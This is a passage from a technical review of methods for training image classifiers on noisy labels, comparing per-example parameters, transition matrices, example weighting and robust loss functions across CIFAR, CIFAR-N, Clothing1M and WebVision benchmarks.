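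SOP trails ELR by 5.5 points at 80% noise, possibly because SOP assumes errors are rare, and at this noise rate most pictures need a non-zero variable. The two papers also describe the noise differently. For ELR, the random replacement labels could be correct by chance, which would leave about 14,000 correct labels at 80% noise. SOP's description allows only wrong replacements, which would leave 10,000.

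A random replacement label is rarely the correct one on CIFAR-100, so the two definitions of noise are nearly the same there. At 80% noise, SOP scored 30.2% and ELR 29.8%. But the noise definition can't be the only difference between the experiments, because plain training on CIFAR-10 did worse in the ELR paper than in the SOP paper, even though the ELR paper's noise was apparently milder.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also tested SOP+, which adds two common techniques. One encourages consistent predictions for altered copies of a picture, and the other discourages predicting some classes too rarely. SOP+ reached 94.0% on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, slightly ahead of the 93.3% for ELR+, a similarly extended version of ELR. SOP without the additions reached only 68.3%, so the per-example variables alone can't account for the SOP+ score.

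The basic variables add little training time. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, plain training took 0.9 hours, SOP took 1.0 and SOP+ took 2.1. DivideMix, a competing method that trains two networks, took 5.4 hours.

ELR also worked well with class-dependent noise. When 40% of the labels in affected classes were changed to one specific other class, ELR scored 90.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.1% for plain training. On CIFAR-100, ELR scored 73.3% and plain training 42.7%. The noise rate was below the 50% tipping point in each class.

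### When per-example parameters do harm

All these methods treat strong disagreement between the network and a label as a sign that the label is wrong. They can therefore discount the correct label on the odd-looking dog from the first section. A shift parameter fits most of that label in the network's place, a temperature reduces the label's effect on training, and ELR pushes the network further towards predicting "cat".

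The results without added errors suggest that this does little harm to overall accuracy. Auxiliary variables and data parameters gave small gains, and Tibshirani's shifts made almost no difference. But accuracy on rare kinds of picture could fall without changing the average much, and these experiments didn't measure it separately.

The opposite problem arises when the network learns to predict the wrong labels, as it can when annotators label every husky as a wolf. The per-example parameters then have no mismatch between prediction and label to correct.

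A network's predictions can also be too poor to serve as targets. Huang and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the labels randomised. Self-adaptive training usually had the lower test error, but ordinary training could do better when the network was about a tenth of the standard size. Networks that small hadn't learned enough for their predictions to improve on the given labels.

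Some evidence from speech also suggests that per-example parameters can overfit clean data. In *Dynamic Curriculum Learning via Data Parameters for Noise Robust Keyword Spotting*, Higuchi, Saxena and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to detect the phrase "Hey Siri". With clean recordings, giving each one its own temperature raised the share of missed phrases from 2.37% to 2.40%, and adding class temperatures raised it to 2.47%. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the clean recordings varied too little in difficulty to justify so many extra parameters.

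These increases are tiny, about 4 and 13 more misses among the test's 13,186 recordings of the phrase, and the researchers trained each model from only one random starting point. When they added recordings with background noise to the training set, temperatures for individual recordings reduced misses from 2.22% to 2.13%. Class temperatures alone, each learned from many recordings, reduced misses to 2.28% with clean training data and 2.06% with the added noise.

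## Parameters shared across examples: noise layers, learned weights and robust losses

Per-example parameters model each labelling error separately, which is wasteful when annotators keep making the same mistake. If they label 30% of dogs as cats, one number can describe thousands of errors, and every mislabelled dog helps to estimate it.

### The noise layer

Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014), in *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, built such numbers into the network as an extra layer after softmax. The classifier predicts the true label, and the layer uses a transition matrix to convert that prediction into probabilities for the given label:

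probability of given label j = Σᵢ qⱼᵢ × (classifier's probability of true class i)

Here qⱼᵢ is the probability that a picture of class i gets the label j. Training compares the converted prediction with the given label and adjusts both the classifier and the matrix. Afterwards, developers remove the layer and use the classifier alone.

Suppose annotators label 30% of dogs as cats and never mislabel a cat. For the dog labelled "cat", the classifier again gives probabilities of 0.95 for dog and 0.05 for cat. The predicted chance of the label "cat" is then 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.335, so the loss falls from 3.0 to 1.1.

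The gradient falls further. Dogs account for 0.285 of the 0.335 probability of the label "cat", or 85%. The layer in effect replaces that label with "85% likely to be a dog", so the gradient on the dog score is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 instead of 0.95. A correct label still gives a gradient of size 0.05, because in this example only dogs get the label "dog".

Among 100 such dogs, the 30 wrong labels now exert a total pull of about 3.0 and the 70 correct ones a pull of 3.5. Because the correct labels pull harder, the classifier's probability for dog can rise to 1. Without the layer, the pulls would balance at a probability of 0.7.

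The matrix has only 100 entries for CIFAR-10, compared with the 500,000 auxiliary variables that Hu and colleagues used, but it grows to a million entries for ImageNet's thousand classes. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with AlexNet after making half the training labels wrong. They spread the errors from each class over ten other randomly chosen classes.

| Training pictures | Wrong labels | Matrix | Validation accuracy |
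|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | None added | None | 60.2% |
| 0.6 million | None added | None | 51.5% |
| 1.2 million | 50% | None | 46.3% |
| 1.2 million | 50% | Learned | 54.8% |
| 1.2 million | 50% | True matrix supplied | 58.6% |

The learned matrix recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, and the true matrix recovered nearly all of it. Training with either matrix beat training on half as many pictures with no added label errors. The wrong labels were therefore useful, probably because each one narrowed the true class to a few candidates.

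In a harder test, the researchers changed 40% of the labels to classes that a trained network tends to confuse with the true class. Accuracy was 49.5% without a matrix, 53.3% with a learned matrix and 56.7% with the true matrix.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues had to adjust the matrix after every training step to keep its entries valid probabilities. Goldberger and Ben-Reuven proposed a version in 2017 that uses a second softmax layer instead. In *MentorNet* (2018), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues tested this version on a 101-layer residual network after replacing 40% of the labels at random. It reached 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100, only one percentage point above ordinary training on both.

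### Classifier and matrix can trade roles

The given labels show only the combined effect of the classifier and the matrix. If 70% of dog images have the label "dog", many combinations of the two fit equally well.

| Classifier's probability of dog for each dog | Share of dogs labelled cat, according to the matrix | Predicted share of dogs labelled dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 70% |
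| 0.7 | 0% | 70% |

Only the top row gives the classifier developers want. In the bottom row, the classifier has learned the annotators' habit and the matrix has no effect. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't make it possible to tell which combination is right.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues dealt with it by favouring matrices that represent more label errors. They first trained the classifier with a matrix that represented no errors, for 5 of 100 epochs on SVHN and 30 of 100 on CIFAR-10. Then they let the matrix change, with a penalty on the squares of its entries. The entries for each true class must add up to 1, so the penalty is smallest when they are spread evenly. This pushes the matrix to account for errors that the classifier has started to learn.

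They also proved, under strong assumptions, that the true matrix has the smallest diagonal sum of all the matrices that fit the labels. In the table, with cats always labelled correctly, the sums are 1.7, 1.875 and 2. But too large a penalty produces a matrix that overstates the error rate, and developers can't tune the penalty without clean data. On SVHN, the learned matrix was almost identical to the true one. Adding the noise layer raised the noise rate that the network could tolerate from about 30% to about 70%.

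Another solution is to estimate the matrix from pictures whose class is nearly certain. If a developer can find pictures that are almost certainly dogs, the share of them labelled "cat" is a direct estimate of the corresponding matrix entry. However, these pictures may be unusually clear, and annotators mislabel clear pictures less often than other dog pictures. The matrix would then understate the noise.

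Trusted labels avoid that bias if they come from a random sample. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen dog images would estimate a 30% error rate to within about three percentage points. That is practical for ten classes, but a thousand classes would require a million checks.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues added an "outlier" class for pictures that show none of the dataset's classes, but this class required trusted examples. If outliers get random labels, the model predicts the same labels whether it classifies a picture as certainly an outlier or as equally likely to belong to any of the dataset's classes. To separate the two cases, they added pictures they knew to be outliers, 20,000 of them in the ImageNet experiment.

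### Forward correction, and when it hurts

In 2017, Patrini and colleagues proposed forward correction, which estimates the matrix first and then holds it fixed while the classifier trains. Fixing the matrix prevents the classifier and the matrix from each learning what the other should, but any errors in the estimate remain uncorrected during training.

These mistakes can substantially reduce accuracy. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) trained ResNet-34 without correction, with a correction using an estimated matrix, and with one using the true matrix. They reported accuracy at the epoch that did best on held-out images with noisy labels. For class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, they replaced the correct label of each mislabelled image with the next class in the list.

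| Dataset and noise | No correction | Estimated matrix | True matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 87.0% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 53.8% | 54.6% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 80.1% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 58.7% | 39.2% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 18.1% | 9.0% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 42.7% | 34.4% | 70.8% |

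On CIFAR-100, the estimated matrix lowered accuracy at every noise rate tested, by almost 20 points at 20% symmetric noise. This is probably because the matrix has 10,000 entries to estimate, with only 500 pictures per class. On CIFAR-10, where the matrix has 100 entries and each class has 5,000 pictures, the estimated matrix usually raised accuracy slightly.

The SOP paper by Liu and colleagues lists the same 39.2% next to 51.4% for plain training, which makes the drop look smaller. Its forward-correction figures match Zhang and Sabuncu's exactly, but its plain-training figures don't. The 51.4% therefore probably comes from a separate experiment, and the 58.7% is the fairer comparison.

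The true matrix helped most when the errors followed a narrow pattern. With class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed at about 71% whether 10% or 40% of the labels were wrong. The matrix narrowed each label to two candidate classes, and the classifier could usually tell them apart from the image. Symmetric noise leaves every class as a candidate, so knowing the matrix helps less.

Even the true matrix doesn't prevent memorisation. If the classifier is certain that the dog labelled "cat" is a dog, the predicted chance of the label "cat" is 0.30 and the loss is 1.2. If it becomes certain that the picture shows a cat, the loss falls to zero. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that, provided each label is most probable for its own class, a network able to memorise its training set gets the lowest loss by repeating every given label, exactly as it would without the matrix. In the dog example,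 the noise layer reduces the wrong label's pull towards "cat" from 0.95 to 0.10 but doesn't eliminate it.

### Noise that depends on the picture

A single matrix gives every picture of a dog the same chance of a wrong label. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, let the chance vary from picture to picture. They trained a network to predict which of 1,000 common words a photograph's caption contained. The label errors were mostly omissions, since people don't mention everything they see and might include a bicycle in the foreground but ignore one against a distant wall.

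For each word, the network estimates how likely the object it names is to be present, and how likely a person is to mention that object if it is present and if it is absent. The mention probabilities act as a small transition matrix, which the network calculates separately for each image from its features.

Suppose the network gives a 90% probability that a picture contains a bicycle, but no caption mentions one. An ordinary classifier would have a loss of 2.3. If the network also estimates that people would mention this bicycle only 20% of the time, and would never mention an absent one, the predicted chance of a mention is 18%. The loss falls to 0.2, and the network can keep predicting the bicycle.

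Misra and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks the pictures that have a label above those that don't. For 73 kinds of object, they could check the predictions against a full list of what each picture showed. The ordinary model scored 63.7, and the new model's estimates of presence scored 66.8. Both models learned from captions, and both fell well short of a model trained on the full lists, which scored 76.3.

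Most of the gain in predicting caption words came from letting the noise depend on the picture. The ordinary model scored 34.0 on all 1,000 words. Estimating one set of mention probabilities per word, regardless of the picture, raised the score to 34.3, and calculating them from each picture raised it to 36.3. This comparison used the captions as the correct answers, so it measures how well the models predict what people mention rather than what is in the picture.

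The extra freedom makes the identifiability problem worse. The part of the model that estimates mentions uses the same image features as the part that estimates presence, so in principle it could explain every label by itself. Misra and colleagues limited this by fixing the mention probabilities for the first two epochs, so that the model assumed people mention exactly what is present, and then letting them change for two more.

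A noise model that depends on the picture also cannot correct for huskies that annotators always label as wolves, because it could fit those labels equally well by learning to classify huskies as wolves.

### Learned example weights

Other methods learn how much weight to give each example, without changing the predicted label. In MentorNet, a small second network calculates a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the example's loss. This network's inputs are the loss, the difference between that loss and a running average, the given label, and how far training has progressed. It uses the same parameters for every example, although the weights it calculates differ.

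Jiang and colleagues tested two versions. One needs no clean labels and imitates a fixed formula, which gives full weight to examples with a small loss and reduces the weight linearly to zero as the loss grows. If the weight starts to fall at a loss of 1 and reaches zero at a loss of 5, the dog labelled cat, with its loss of 3.0, has a weight of 0.5.

The other version learns from examples whose labels someone has checked. The researchers trained the second network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures with known true labels, teaching it to output 1 for a correct given label and 0 for a wrong one. They updated it twice as the classifier improved. For CIFAR-100, they reused the network trained on CIFAR-10, so they needed no true labels from CIFAR-100.

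The table shows accuracy for a 101-layer residual network. "Self-paced" is an older rule that simply leaves out examples whose loss exceeds a threshold.

| Dataset and share of labels replaced | Ordinary | Self-paced | MentorNet, fixed formula | MentorNet, learned from checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 69% | 85% | 77% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 18% | 28% | 33% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 45% | 55% | 56% | 68% |
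| CIFAR-100, 80% | 8% | 13% | 14% | 35% |

The learned version was clearly the best, and the CIFAR-100 results suggest that the signs of a wrong label carry over from one dataset to another. But both datasets had randomly replaced labels, which may have made those signs unusually similar. The gains were also much smaller for a network with 1.7 million weights, probably because it had memorised less to begin with. It improved from 73% to 76% on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise.

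Jiang and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, which also understates how well ordinary training can do. They acknowledge that stopping earlier might have given better results, but argue that the right time to stop is hard to choose in advance.

Clean data can also guide the weights more directly. Zhang and Sabuncu describe a 2018 method by Ren and colleagues that gives more weight to examples whose gradients resemble those from a small clean dataset. The dog labelled cat would get less weight, because it pushes the scores in the opposite direction to correctly labelled dogs. Meta-Weight-Net, from 2019, trains a small network to compute each example's weight from its loss, so that training on the weighted examples reduces the loss on clean pictures.

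Without clean data, a weighting rule based on loss can down-weight a rare class as if its labels were wrong. Suppose the training set has many dogs and very few wolves, and the classifier gives the correct label on a wolf picture a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.6, so the formula above gives this picture a weight of 0.1, well below the 0.5 for the dog labelled cat. The classifier then learns even less about wolves, and their losses stay high.

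A clean set helps only if it includes the rare class. If one picture in a thousand shows a wolf, a random sample of 1,000 clean pictures will contain about one wolf. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have equal numbers of pictures per class, so Jiang and colleagues' results don't show how MentorNet handles rare classes.

Giving hard examples more weight has the opposite drawback, because mislabelled examples also gain influence. Focal loss multiplies each example's loss by a power of 1 minus the probability of the given label. With a power of 2, the dog labelled cat keeps 90% of its weight, while a correctly labelled dog whose label has probability 0.95 keeps only 0.25%. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with the 101-layer network, focal loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69% to 65% at 40% noise, although it helped at 80%.

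### Fixed robust losses

Developers can also replace cross-entropy with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. These losses have no parameters to learn, so they are a useful baseline for adaptive methods. If a fixed loss performs as well as an adaptive method, the adaptive parameters provide no added benefit.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a simple condition for robustness. They call a loss L symmetric if its values for all k possible labels of a picture x always add up to the same constant C, whatever the classifier f predicts:

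L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), k) = C

Under symmetric noise at a rate η, a picture keeps its true label with probability 1 − η. Otherwise it gets one of the other k − 1 labels, whose losses add up to C minus the loss on the true label. The average loss on noisy labels is therefore

constant + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × loss on the true label

With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor in brackets is 0.56. The noise shrinks the differences between classifiers but doesn't change which one is best. The factor is positive below a noise rate of (k − 1)/k, the same threshold that Oyen and colleagues give for symmetric noise.

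The result for class-dependent noise is weaker because it requires the plurality condition and assumes that some classifier achieves zero loss on the true labels, an assumption Ghosh and colleagues concede is restrictive.

Mean absolute error is symmetric, unlike cross-entropy. For a single label it equals 2 − 2p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to that label, so its sum over all k possible labels is always 2k − 2. In the dog example, the wrong label and a correct label each pull on the scores with a strength of 0.095, so one correct label is enough to cancel one wrong one.

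The same property makes training slow. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each a probability of about 0.01. The gradient that raises the labelled class's score then has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy, but only 0.02 under mean absolute error. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the gradient of mean absolute error can quickly become very small. Zhang and Sabuncu add that mean absolute error, unlike cross-entropy, does not emphasise difficult examples, an emphasis that helps when their labels are correct.

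Mean absolute error did well in tests by Ghosh and colleagues. At 60% symmetric noise, its accuracy was 98.0% on MNIST and 53.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.9% and 30.8% for cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu found that it did worse than cross-entropy with deeper networks, even without added label errors. In that setting, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 peaked at 38.3% in 2,000 epochs of training, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

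Zhang and Sabuncu therefore proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Generalized cross-entropy loss becomes cross-entropy as its parameter q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it is mean absolute error, apart from a constant factor. "Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels" used q = 0.7 in most experiments. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, this loss reached 66.8% test accuracy, compared with 58.7% for cross-entropy and 15.8% for mean absolute error.

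It also beat forward correction with the true matrix, which reached 63.2%. With 40% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, forward correction with the true matrix did better, by 70.8% to 47.2%. A fixed loss treats all wrong labels alike, so it can't exploit a narrow pattern of errors.

Robust losses don't prevent memorisation either. Liu and colleagues point out, when introducing SOP, that fitting every given label still gives the lowest possible absolute-error loss. The proof that symmetric losses are robust compares average losses over all possible images, so it doesn't cover a training set small enough to memorise.

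### What the 2026 losses add

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) showed in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* that a symmetric loss need not make training slow. They make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all possible labels. Doing this to cross-entropy gives the multi-class unhinged loss, which is the average of all the class scores minus the score of the labelled class.

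This loss pulls the labelled class's score up with the same strength throughout training. With 100 classes, that strength is 0.99, which matches cross-entropy's at the start of training. The table compares the strengths of the pull on that score. Its first two columns of numbers use the dog picture and only two classes.

| Loss | Correct label, "dog" | Wrong label, "cat" | Untrained network, 100 classes |
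|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.02 |
| Multi-class unhinged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The pull never fades, so the scores could grow without limit. To prevent this, the researchers rescale them to a fixed length. They also blend the unhinged loss with mean absolute error and call the result α-MAE. On CIFAR-100 without added errors, α-MAE reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for mean absolute error and 77.3% for cross-entropy. At 40% symmetric noise, α-MAE reached 65.9% and cross-entropy 47.8%.

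These results depend heavily on the learning-rate schedule. With 40% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, α-MAE scored 42.0% when the rate fell along a cosine curve, less than cross-entropy's 45.5%. When the rate stayed constant until a single drop near the end, α-MAE scored 65.0% and cross-entropy 49.1%. The schedule alone changed α-MAE's score by 23 points, which is more than most of the differences between competing losses.

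*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) addresses memorisation late in training. In its CIFAR-100 experiments, accuracy with generalised cross-entropy and another robust loss rises quickly at first, then levels off or falls under several kinds of noise.

They suspect that as a network memorises a wrong label, it also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes. Part of their loss therefore compares the labelled class with each other class separately, using only those two classes' probabilities. When the labelled class still has a low probability, even a small rise in an unrelated class's probability changes the comparison sharply, which discourages the network from memorising the label this way.

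One of Hu and Ma's losses, BEF, reached 54.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 60% image-dependent noise, while cross-entropy reached 24.7%. Without added errors, BEF was still slightly better, at 71.9% to 71.4%. Hu and Ma present their explanation as a hypothesis.

The next table compares these fixed losses with adaptive methods on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. All results are for ResNet-34, but they come from three papers with different training settings.

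| Method | What it learns about the noise | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | Estimated matrix | 39.2% | 31.1% | 19.1% | 9.0% |
| Forward correction | Nothing; true matrix supplied | 63.2% | 54.7% | 44.6% | 24.8% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | Nothing | 66.8% | 61.8% | 53.2% | 29.2% |
| BEF | Nothing | 69.5% | 64.6% | 56.5% | 32.8% |
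| SOP | Per-example variables | 74.7% | 70.1% | 60.3% | 30.2% |

SOP leads by about five points at 20% and 40% noise, but falls behind BEF at 80%. Adaptive parameters can therefore beat a good fixed loss, but a badly estimated matrix performs worse than either.

### Does adaptivity alone help?

All the adaptive methods described so far either fit labelling errors with parameters other than the classifier's weights or reduce the errors' influence on those weights. Many other trainable components do neither. For example, some networks learn the shape of their activation function, the simple curve that a neuron applies to its input before passing on the result.

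A trainable activation function has no separate component to absorb label errors. It applies the same curve to correctly labelled and mislabelled images, and that curve stays in the network after training. Its parameters are trained on the same loss as the ordinary weights, so they change to fit the given labels, including the wrong ones. The function might still help indirectly by making the true classes easier to learn, but it could equally make memorisation easier.

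Misra and colleagues tested a similar question: whether their gain came from the noise model itself or only from the parameters it added to the network. They built a comparison network with the same number of parameters but no noise model. It had four extra output layers, each trained on the given labels, and its final prediction was the average of all the output layers.

| Network and data | Original | Extra layers, no noise model | Noise model |
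|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, captions | 34.0 | 33.8 | 36.3 |
| Simpler classifier, captions | 29.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 |
| Main network, Flickr tags | 5.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 |

The extra layers gave no improvement in any of the three comparisons, even after the researchers tuned the training settings extensively. The same number of parameters did help when the researchers arranged them to separate what a picture shows from what people say about it.

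These scores measure agreement with human captions and tags, not with true labels, and extra output layers are not activation functions. A direct test would be to train the same network with fixed and with trainable activation functions on images with known label errors, then count how often each version repeats the wrong labels.

MentorNet's results support the same conclusion. The version that imitated a fixed formula scored only one point higher than the self-paced rule on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, and eight points lower on CIFAR-10. The large gains came when the second network had learned from 5,000 checked labels, which gave it information that the noisy labels did not contain.

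## Trials on datasets whose labels are naturally wrong

MentorNet was effective because 5,000 checked labels helped it detect labels that had been replaced at random. Annotators and search engines make different mistakes, so success on these injected errors may not carry over to naturally wrong labels.

Natural labelling errors tend to occur on images that resemble another class. Annotators may well label a small, blurry truck as an automobile, but they rarely label a clear one as a frog. The same images are likely to be hard for a classifier, so its early predictions may be less useful for spotting these errors.

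Web datasets also contain pictures that belong to none of the listed classes. An image search for "husky" may return a sledge, and if the dataset has no sledge class, every available label is wrong. An ordinary transition matrix has no row for such a picture. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, point out that a picture with a high loss in such a dataset may be hard but correctly labelled, may belong to another listed class, or may belong to none. Their method compares the network's predictions for two altered copies of each picture and, if the predictions differ widely, treats the picture as belonging to no listed class.

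### Human labels for CIFAR

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* introduced CIFAR-10N, the Mechanical Turk labels mentioned earlier, and CIFAR-100N. In both, the original CIFAR labels serve as the true ones, and the test sets are unchanged.

Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 picture. A single worker's labels are wrong for about 18% of pictures, and a majority vote reduces this to 9.0%. A "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, has a noise rate of 40.2%. People made all these errors, but the selection makes them far more common than in ordinary annotation.

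All three workers chose the same label for 60.27% of the pictures, and that label matched the original for 59.79% of all pictures. They therefore agreed on a different label for about 0.5%, or roughly 240 pictures. The original CIFAR-10 labels may be wrong for some of these.

In CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each picture, choosing first a broad group and then a class. The noise rate is 40.2%, but some of the "wrong" labels are defensible. For example, when a picture shows a man holding a flatfish, the CIFAR-100 label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

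Workers used some labels far more than others. Each class has 500 pictures, but "man" appears at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. For pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong. These classes fail the plurality condition, so the labels alone aren't enough to identify the correct class.

To test whether the errors depended on the picture, the researchers divided each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar pictures. The error probabilities differed between groups far more than chance would explain. The researchers then created artificial errors that had the same transition matrix as the human errors but did not depend on the picture. With ordinary training, a ResNet-34 reached 86.7% accuracy on the artificial version of the worst set and 77.7% on the human version.

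Methods that use the network's own predictions lost much less accuracy. DivideMix was only 0.3 points less accurate with the human errors than with the artificial ones, and ELR was 1.6 points more accurate. These predictions therefore remained useful despite look-alike errors, at least on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100N, even ordinary training was only 1.2 points less accurate with the human errors.

Other researchers are trying to make artificial errors more realistic. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* describes a method that distorts pictures, classifies them with a group of models, and uses a randomly chosen model's prediction as the training label. One test measures how closely the resulting labels resemble human uncertainty about the same pictures.

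### What the extra variables add on CIFAR-N

The table compares results on these labels. SOP+, the enhanced version of sparse over-parameterisation, gives each image variables that can absorb an error in its label. The SOP+ figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the rest from the CIFAR-N study.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary | Forward correction | ELR+ | DivideMix | SOP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
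| CIFAR-10, original | None added | 92.9% | 93.0% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 86.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 91.1% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, original | None added | 76.7% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 57.0% | 66.7% | 71.1% | 67.8% |

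SOP+ beat ordinary training by 15.5 points on the worst CIFAR-10N labels and by 12.3 points on CIFAR-100N. But this comparison changes several things at once. SOP+ used an 18-layer network, while the others used ResNet-34, and it added two training terms, for consistency and class balance.

The first row suggests that these differences matter. SOP+ was 3.5 points more accurate than ordinary training even on CIFAR-10's original labels, which contain few errors. With the worst labels, it still scored slightly higher than ordinary training did with the original ones. Removing the influence of every wrong label probably would not produce that result by itself.

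Subtracting the 3.5-point advantage leaves about 12 points on the worst labels. The per-example variables may not account for all of that either, since the additional terms can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. Liu and colleagues tested only SOP+ on CIFAR-N, so there is no result for the variables alone.

The SOP paper's experiments with symmetric noise on CIFAR-100 give a rough idea of how much of the improvement comes from SOP's variables and how much from the additions in SOP+. At a noise rate of 20%, accuracy was 51.4% with ordinary training, 74.7% with plain SOP and 78.8% with SOP+, so most of the improvement came with the variables. At 80%, the figures were 20.2%, 30.2% and 63.3%, so most of it came with the additions. The two versions of SOP also used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the additions.

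The choice of competitors also affects how strong SOP+ looks. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with DivideMix, which scored 3.3 points higher than SOP+ on CIFAR-100N, or with PES, which scored 70.4% there. Both were slightly behind SOP+ on the worst CIFAR-10N labels. DivideMix trains two networks and blends images, so its lead on CIFAR-100N doesn't show that per-example variables are inferior.

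Methods that use transition matrices helped less. Forward correction gained 2.1 points on the worst labels and 1.5 on CIFAR-100N. Another, T-Revision, gained 2.8 points on the worst labels but lost 4.0 on CIFAR-100N. This resembles the injected-noise results, in which estimated matrices were much less reliable with 100 classes than with ten.

### Clothing1M and WebVision

Clothing1M has a million training pictures from shopping websites, divided into 14 classes. An automatic process assigned the labels from the surrounding text, and about 38% are wrong, judging by a subset that people checked. The dataset also has 15,000 validation and 10,000 test pictures with clean labels.

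Liu and colleagues used SOP without the two additional terms on this dataset and reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training, 69.8% for forward correction and 72.9% for ELR. This is better evidence for the variables than the CIFAR-N results, though the figures for the other methods again come from other papers.

The 4.4-point gain is much smaller than the 25 points SOP gained on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise. One likely reason is that the Clothing1M network had less opportunity to memorise wrong labels, because it was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the noisy data for only ten epochs.

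WebVision contains about 2.4 million pictures that its creators found by searching Google and Flickr for ImageNet's 1,000 class names. Liu and colleagues estimate its noise rate at around 20%. Researchers often train on a smaller version with 50 classes and about 66,000 pictures, then test on both WebVision's validation pictures and ImageNet's.

On the smaller version, SOP scored 76.6% on the WebVision pictures and 69.1% on the ImageNet ones, compared with 76.2% and 68.7% for ELR. Liu and colleagues list no result for ordinary training, so these figures don't show how much SOP's variables improved accuracy.

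Even the ranking of methods depends on the test set. MentorMix, which combines example weighting with blended images, scored 76.0% on the WebVision test images, just below SOP, but 72.9% on the ImageNet test images, almost four points above SOP. Both methods used the same network design.

### Web errors at known rates

WebVision and Clothing1M each have one fixed noise rate, which researchers know only approximately. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built datasets with label errors from the web at ten known rates, from zero to 80%.

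One set of trials started with Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 everyday classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. The pictures came from Google image search. Three to five people checked whether each label was correct, making about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 pictures.

The errors came from replacing correctly labelled pictures with mislabelled ones from the web. For example, a picture of a toy that a web search had labelled "dog" might replace a correctly labelled picture of a dog. Comparison versions had symmetric noise, which keeps the original picture and changes its label.

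All methods used the same network design, and the researchers searched for good settings for each method at every noise rate. The table shows accuracy for networks trained from scratch, averaged over the ten noise rates. Each result is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet, symmetric | Mini-ImageNet, web | Cars, symmetric | Cars, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
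| Ordinary training | 58.3% | 64.9% | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Learned noise layer | 58.7% | 64.6% | 53.9% | 77.6% |
| MentorNet, fixed rule | 61.8% | 65.1% | 56.8% | 78.9% |
| Tuned dropout | 59.3% | 65.7% | 62.8% | 84.1% |
| MentorMix | 70.9% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 83.6% |

Web noise did much less damage than symmetric noise at the same rates, but it was harder to correct. At 50% noise on Mini-ImageNet, MentorMix improved on ordinary training by 16.3 points with symmetric noise but by only 2.4 with web noise. On Cars with web noise, well-tuned dropout did slightly better than MentorMix.

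The learned noise layer made almost no difference with either kind of error. Many of the web pictures belonged to no listed class, so a transition matrix could not describe them. However, the comparison may understate the layer's value because it takes each method's result at its best point in training. This gives ordinary training the benefit of ideal early stopping, which removes any damage from later memorisation.

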